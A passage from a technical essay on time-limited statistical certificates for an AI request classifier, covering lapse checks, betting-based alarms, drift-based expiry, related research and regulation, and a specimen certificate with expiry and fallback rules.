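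Suppose r_max is 15% and the operator wants 97.5% confidence. The exact binomial upper bound on the miss rate is BETA.INV(0.975, misses + 1, labels − misses). With 20 misses in 200 recent labels, the bound is 15.02% and the certificate lapses, but with 21 misses in 210, it is 14.9% and the certificate continues. At an observed miss rate of 10%, the operator therefore needs about 210 labels to keep the certificate, which takes the clerk just over four days.

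A check this small would often end a good certificate. If the true miss rate is 10%, the sample contains more than 21 misses almost half the time. Larger samples leave more room for chance:

| Recent labels | Days to collect | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | If it is 11.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 4 | 21 | 56% | 23% |
| 400 | 8 | 45 | 82% | 38% |
| 600 | 12 | 72 | 95% | 56% |
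| 1,000 | 20 | 127 | over 99% | 80% |

The last column shows an unlucky calibration, where the miss rate equals the allowance. The certificate is still true, but it fails one check in five even with 1,000 labels. An operator who wants a lapse rule therefore has to set r_max well above the allowance or accept some unnecessary lapses.

When the clerk can't establish a request's category, the alarm monitor treats the request as covered because the operator has to prove harm, but a lapse check should treat it as a miss because the operator then has to prove safety.

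The operator can also run the lapse check as a series of bets and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The operator now bets that the miss rate is below 15%. If the true rate is 10%, the best bet multiplies wealth by 1.059 after each covered request and by 0.667 after each miss, and wealth takes about 340 labels on average to reach 40. Being able to look at any time therefore requires about 130 extra labels.

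Wealth of 40 is evidence only that the miss rate was below 15% at some point during the test. If the system missed 5% of requests at first, wealth would typically reach 40 after about 110 labels, or just over two days, but this would be no evidence about the third day. Any certificate based on past cases needs a further assumption about how much the risk could have risen since.

### A lifetime from an assumed rate of drift

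The simplest assumption is that the risk rises by at most g a week. After t weeks, it is at most u + gt, so it stays within the limit for

lifetime = (r_max − u)/g.

With an allowance of 0.119, a limit of 0.15 and an assumed rise of 0.003 a week, the lifetime is (0.15 − 0.119)/0.003, or about ten weeks.

The certificate's validity period starts before deployment, because the calibration labels are already ten days old on average when the sample is complete. That leaves about 60 days of use.

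The operator should also set the certificate to expire after a fixed number of requests, here 30,000. If traffic doubles, the same excess risk produces twice as many misses a day. Some drift comes from use itself, as when customers write again after a miss.

The formula gives a way to compare calibration choices:

| Calibration | Allowance | Lifetime at 0.003 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels, α = 0.10 | 14.4% | 2 weeks |
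| 1,000 labels, α = 0.10, one of ten certificates sharing an error budget | 12.8% | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 labels, α = 0.10 | 11.9% | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 labels, α = 0.08 | 9.7% | 18 weeks |
| 1,000 labels, α = 0.05 | 6.4% | 29 weeks |

A certificate based on 200 labels is quick to issue but lasts only two weeks. Lowering α makes a certificate last longer but also makes the prediction sets larger. Sharing an error budget among certificates keeps their errors from adding up but makes each one expire sooner.

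### Testing the assumed rate

The lifetime estimate is only as reliable as the weekly rise of 0.003 it uses. Ten weeks of monitoring gives 3,500 labels, which are too few to estimate that rise well. A straight line fitted to them has a standard error of about 0.0019 a week, so even a flat record is compatible with a rise of 0.0037 a week. After 26 weeks, the standard error falls to about 0.00045, which is small enough to distinguish a rise of 0.003 from zero.

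An operator with older labelled requests that the developers kept out of training can use them to set the expiry condition before deployment. The operator runs the current model on these requests and computes the miss rate at the new threshold for each past week. The expiry condition should be based on the largest rise over any period as long as the planned lifetime, rather than on the average slope. If the miss rate was flat for nine weeks and rose by three percentage points in the tenth, the average rise was only 0.3 points a week, but a certificate issued at the end of the ninth week would have used up its margin within a week.

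Some changes are too large for a certificate of any lifetime to remain valid through them, but they happen on a known date. If the miss rate jumps every December, the certificate should end on 30 November, regardless of the lifetime the formula gives.

At each renewal, the operator can test for drift again by applying the old threshold to the new calibration sample. Suppose the old threshold misses 130 of the 1,000 new requests, compared with 99 of the 1,000 old ones, and the midpoints of the two samples are nine weeks apart. The miss rate has risen by 3.1 percentage points, give or take 2.8, so the drift could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.007 a week. The higher figure would cut the certificate's lifetime to between four and five weeks. A cautious operator would use that figure until another renewal had narrowed the range.

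### Eligibility that depends on current conditions

A fixed expiry date doesn't account for what has happened since calibration. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) propose a rule for robots that does, in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. A robot's controller predicts how safe each movement will be and adds a margin for prediction errors. A large margin makes the robot slow, while a small one may let it come too close to an obstacle. When no smaller margin qualifies, the controller uses a known fallback margin, which Trakas et al. assume is always large enough.

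For each smaller margin, a gambler bets that the chance of an error exceeding it is below α. The margin is certified once the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. As with the bets on the miss rate, this shows only that the risk was below α at some earlier step. Trakas and colleagues illustrate the danger with simulated share prices and an α of 5%. On day 725, they certified a limit of 2.3% on the daily loss. The chance of a larger loss was below 5% that day, but it later rose above 5% again.

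Their robot may therefore use a certified margin only while

d ≤ α₀ − α,

where α₀ is the highest risk they accept and d is a bound on how much the risk can have risen. The bound adds up the effects of changes in the robot's position, its commands and the disturbances it encounters. Because nobody knows at which step the risk was low, d is the worst case over all the steps of the test. With α₀ = 0.30 and α = 0.25, the robot can use the margin while d is at most 0.05. Certifying it at α = 0.20 takes stronger evidence but raises the permitted d to 0.10.

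The researchers ran 200 simulated maze trials for each of several settings. The estimated risk of the margin in use never exceeded 30%. With adaptive conformal inference, it exceeded 30% at least once in 99.5% of trials, though that method is designed to control only the long-run average. The result depends on a good bound for d, which the researchers could calculate because they had designed the simulation. With their loosest bound and a permitted d of 0.05, the average margin was 97% of the fallback margin, so the certificates made almost no difference. With their tightest bound, it was 52%.

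For the request classifier, α₀ corresponds to r_max and α to the allowance, so the permitted rise is 0.031. The lifetime formula is the special case in which d grows by 0.003 a week and nothing else changes. The operator can add other known changes to the same account:

0.003 × weeks since calibration + change in the mixture of requests ≤ 0.031.

The change in the mixture is the total variation distance between the shares of each kind of request at calibration and their current shares. If phone requests rise from 20% to 21%, this distance is 0.01, and the certificate expires after seven weeks instead of ten. If their share returns to 20% in the eighth week, the operator can use the certificate again. Trakas and colleagues likewise keep their certificates and check at every step whether each one qualifies.

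The addition matters because every condition uses part of the same 0.031. An operator who allowed ten weeks of drift and, separately, a three-point change in the mixture could exceed the limit without breaking either condition.

### Drift over repeated decisions

Drift can also weaken a guarantee on a series of decisions. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) study systems that draft an answer, test it and revise it until the result seems good enough to release. The system cannot solve some tasks, and each further attempt at one raises the chance that a wrong answer will score well. Cho and Sun compare each score with a pool of high scores from earlier wrong answers and turn its rank into a bet. The system releases an answer when the wealth from these bets reaches 1/α, which limits the chance of ever releasing an answer to a task it cannot solve to α.

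Now suppose the ranks no longer follow the distribution assumed when the pool was built, and differ from it by a total variation distance of at most ε at each step. If a bet can multiply wealth by at most M, its expected multiplier rises from 1 to at most 1 + Mε. Over T steps, these small advantages compound, and the bound on false releases becomes

α(1 + Mε)^T.

With α = 0.10, M = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 12.2% after 10 steps, 27% after 50 and 72% after 100. From step 117 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Cho and Sun also describe the case M = 1. The bound then grows more slowly, but wealth could never rise, so the system would never release an answer.

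An operator can turn the bound into an expiry condition. If the system allows at most ten attempts and the operator can tolerate a false-release rate of 15%, the drift ε can be at most about 0.021. A pool that drifts by 0.003 a week would then last seven weeks. Limiting attempts also helps, because fewer attempts leave room for more drift. At the same tolerance, a drift of 0.01 would allow 20 attempts.

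Cho and Sun tested their rule on programming tasks, with a small language model making ten attempts at each. At α = 0.10, the rule released nothing on the 30 tasks the model never solved and released an answer on 77% of the 148 tasks it solved at least once. A rule based on the model's confidence released wrong answers on 77% of the unsolved tasks. The absence of false releases in 30 tasks is encouraging but consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%, and the experiment did not test the effect of drift.

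### How much harm comes before an alarm

A time limit may seem unnecessary if the operator already has a good alarm. But an alarm needs evidence, and evidence of a small violation builds up slowly. Multiplying the ideal detection delays by the number of misses above the allowance gives the harm done before the alarm:

| Miss rate | Ideal delay in days | Excess misses a day | Excess misses before the alarm |
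|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 40 | 110 |
| 0.16 | 10 | 20 | 210 |
| 0.14 | 38 | 10 | 390 |
| 0.13 | 136 | 5 | 740 |

A rise to 13% does more than six times as much total harm before it is detected as a rise to 20%. Halving a small excess halves the daily harm but makes the detection delay about four times as long, so the total harm doubles. The gap is wider in practice, because a monitor whose bets are tuned to large shifts may never raise an alarm at 13%.

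A 60-day lifetime limits the total number of excess misses. If the miss rate rose to 13% on the day of deployment, there would be about 320 excess misses before the certificate expired, instead of 740. With both rules in place, the worst case is a miss rate of about 13.6%, at which the alarm would sound on the expiry date, after about 490 excess misses. Renewal then sets a new threshold and brings the average miss rate back to 10%, even if nobody noticed the rise.

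All these miss rates except 20% and 25% are below or close to r_max, so the operator has already decided that the service can tolerate them for a while. They still exceed the promised 11.9%, and customers bear the extra misses.

### Setting the remaining conditions

Any change to the model, its instructions, the data it reads, the list of categories or the scoring rule should end the certificate at once, unless the operator rescores the 1,000 stored requests and every category's score is unchanged. In that case, with 97.5% confidence, the change affects fewer than 0.4% of such requests, and the operator can reasonably keep the certificate by adding 0.004 to the account above.

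If a hosted model's outputs are repeatable, rescoring 100 stored requests every night would have a 99.4% chance on the first night of revealing an unannounced update that affected 5% of requests.

Changes in the user population are harder to date, unless they follow an event with a known day, such as a launch in another country, a new phone app or a merger. After such an event, requests from the new group should go to staff until the clerk has labelled enough of them. For gradual changes, the operator can count how many of the 500 daily requests are of each kind, which requires no labels. With a week of counts, the operator can estimate a 20% share to within about 1.4 points.

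A few requests outside the stated scope can use up the whole margin. Requests about insurance are all misses, so if the miss rate on other requests is still at the allowance, the overall miss rate reaches 15% when insurance requests make up 3.5% of the total, or about 17 a day. The operator has to send insurance requests to staff to keep the certificate for the other requests.

The operator should base the minimum number of labels on the failure they most need to detect. Suppose this is a miss rate of 20%, and the alarm must usually come within two weeks. The ideal delay is 140 labels, with a standard deviation of about 110, so the operator should require at least 250 labels in every 14 days, or about 18 a day. If fewer arrive, the lack of an alarm is no longer good evidence that the failure hasn't occurred, and the certificate should lapse.

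An alarm based on misses ends the certificate immediately. If a test shows only that the data have changed, the audit that follows needs a deadline. Otherwise, staff could put off the audit until the certificate expired.

The operator also has to choose what replaces the certified system. Trakas and colleagues' fallback margin is useful because its safety doesn't depend on the lapsed certificate. For the request classifier, the equivalent is for staff to handle all 500 requests. An option that requires less staff work is the stricter threshold at the 951st smallest calibration score. Its allowance is 6.4%, so it would remain within the limit for 29 weeks at the assumed rate of drift. The stricter threshold is suitable when a certificate has reached its expiry date, but not when it ended because the model changed. Certifying this threshold adds another 2.5% chance of error.

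### Precedents in measurement and regulation

Laboratories face a similar problem with instruments such as scales. *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, warns that measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use. A single calibration therefore records the uncertainty at one moment. Periodic recalibration can detect when that uncertainty grows and keep errors within a bound.

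ILAC-G24, also published as OIML D 10, is the international guideline on recalibration intervals. According to ILAC's *Guidance Documents (G Series)*, it is meant to help laboratories determine and review these intervals for the equipment they control. The laboratory chooses the interval. Leaving that choice to the user also makes sense for conformal certificates, because drift varies so much between systems. A laboratory, however, can check a scale against a reference weight at any time. Stored requests allow a similar check for changes to the classifier, but detecting a change in the requests or their right answers requires fresh labels.

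The EU's AI Act combines a lapse rule with an alarm rule. *Article 44*, as published by the European Commission, limits certificates from notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) to five years for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, and to four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. An extension requires a new assessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

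Article 44 sets no limit on drift and no statistical test for it. At a drift of 0.003 a week, the request classifier's miss rate could rise by more than 60 percentage points in four years, the legal maximum for a certificate. A margin of 0.031 would last that long only if the drift were below 0.00015 a week. The legal maximum therefore can't replace a lifetime based on the system's own data. The classifier would probably not need an Article 44 certificate, since sorting customer requests is not an obvious high-risk use.

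The Act's timetable has recently changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing standards and national assessment frameworks as the reason. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Article 44 is in a later section, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The rules on how long certificates last therefore seem to apply already, but the requirements a system must meet to keep one do not.

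The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses planned updates to medical devices that use AI. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that such a plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

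An operator could set a renewal procedure in advance, specifying, for example, that a new threshold calculated from 1,000 fresh labels needs no further approval but a new model does. This plan for changing the software doesn't show when the patients or their diseases have changed, so it can't replace monitoring or an expiry date.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below applies these rules to the request classifier. The names, dates and assumed drift are invented, and the other figures follow from the example.

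| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At calibration, the true category was missing from the returned set for at most 11.9% of requests, with 97.5% confidence. |
| Scope | Written requests in English, sent through the web form or phone app, that belong to one of the 12 listed categories |
| Not covered | The risk for a single request, for any subgroup, or for requests that staff select by looking at the system's output |
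| Versions | Classifier 3.1, instructions 7, category list 5, text-cleaning software 2.4. The score is one minus the model's probability. |
| Calibration data | 1,000 requests drawn at random from those received on 1–20 March 2027. The clerk labelled them without seeing the system's answers. |
| Threshold | The 901st smallest calibration score |
| Target level, α | 0.10 |
| Allowance, u | 0.119 |
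| Risk limit, r_max | 0.15 |
| Error budget | 2.5% for a wrong allowance and 2.5% for a false alarm, with a further 2.5% for the fallback threshold. The budget covers this certificate only. |
| Assumed drift | The miss rate rises by at most 0.003 a week. |
| Labels | 50 of about 500 requests a day, chosen at random and labelled by the next working day |
| Monitor | Bets against a miss rate of at most 0.119, with half the initial wealth on a bet of 0.77 and half on a bet of 0.10 |
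| In use from | 22 March 2027 |

Reliance on the certificate ends as soon as any of these conditions applies:

1. The date passes 20 May 2027, or the system has handled 30,000 requests.
2. Anyone changes an item listed under "Versions", unless rescoring the 1,000 stored requests gives identical scores. In that case, add 0.004 to the account in condition 6.
3. The monitor's wealth reaches 40.
4. On 10 April or 30 April, the exact upper bound on the miss rate over the previous 20 days is 15% or higher. With 1,000 labels, this means more than 127 misses. Unresolved requests count as misses.
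5. The clerk has labelled fewer than 250 requests in any 14 days.
6. The account exceeds 0.031. The account is 0.003 for each week since 10 March, plus the change in the mixture of requests, including those outside the scope, plus any additions under condition 2.
7. A test for changes in the data has raised an alarm, and five days later no audit of 200 new labels has put the upper bound on the miss rate below 15%.

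The fallback depends on the reason:

- After condition 1 or 6, use the 951st smallest calibration score as the threshold, provided the account is at most 0.086. Continue to label requests, and hand all requests to staff if the measured miss rate at this threshold gives cause for concern.
- After any other condition, staff handle every request. They can stop when an audit of 200 new labels shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the system's miss rate at the threshold it will use is below 15%.

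Renewal follows a fixed procedure:

1. From 1 to 20 May, reserve the clerk's 1,000 random labels for the next calibration. If the certificate ends early, start a new block of 1,000 with the first request after that date.
2. Choose the model, scoring rule and error budget before examining the new labels.
3. Set the new threshold at the 901st smallest score and calculate its allowance.
4. Apply the old threshold to the new labels, and revise the assumed drift if the miss rate has risen faster than expected.
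5. Calculate the new expiry date from the midpoint of the new sample. If the new allowance is 15% or higher, do not issue a certificate.
6. Record the result, including any failed renewal, and restart the monitor with its own share of the error budget.
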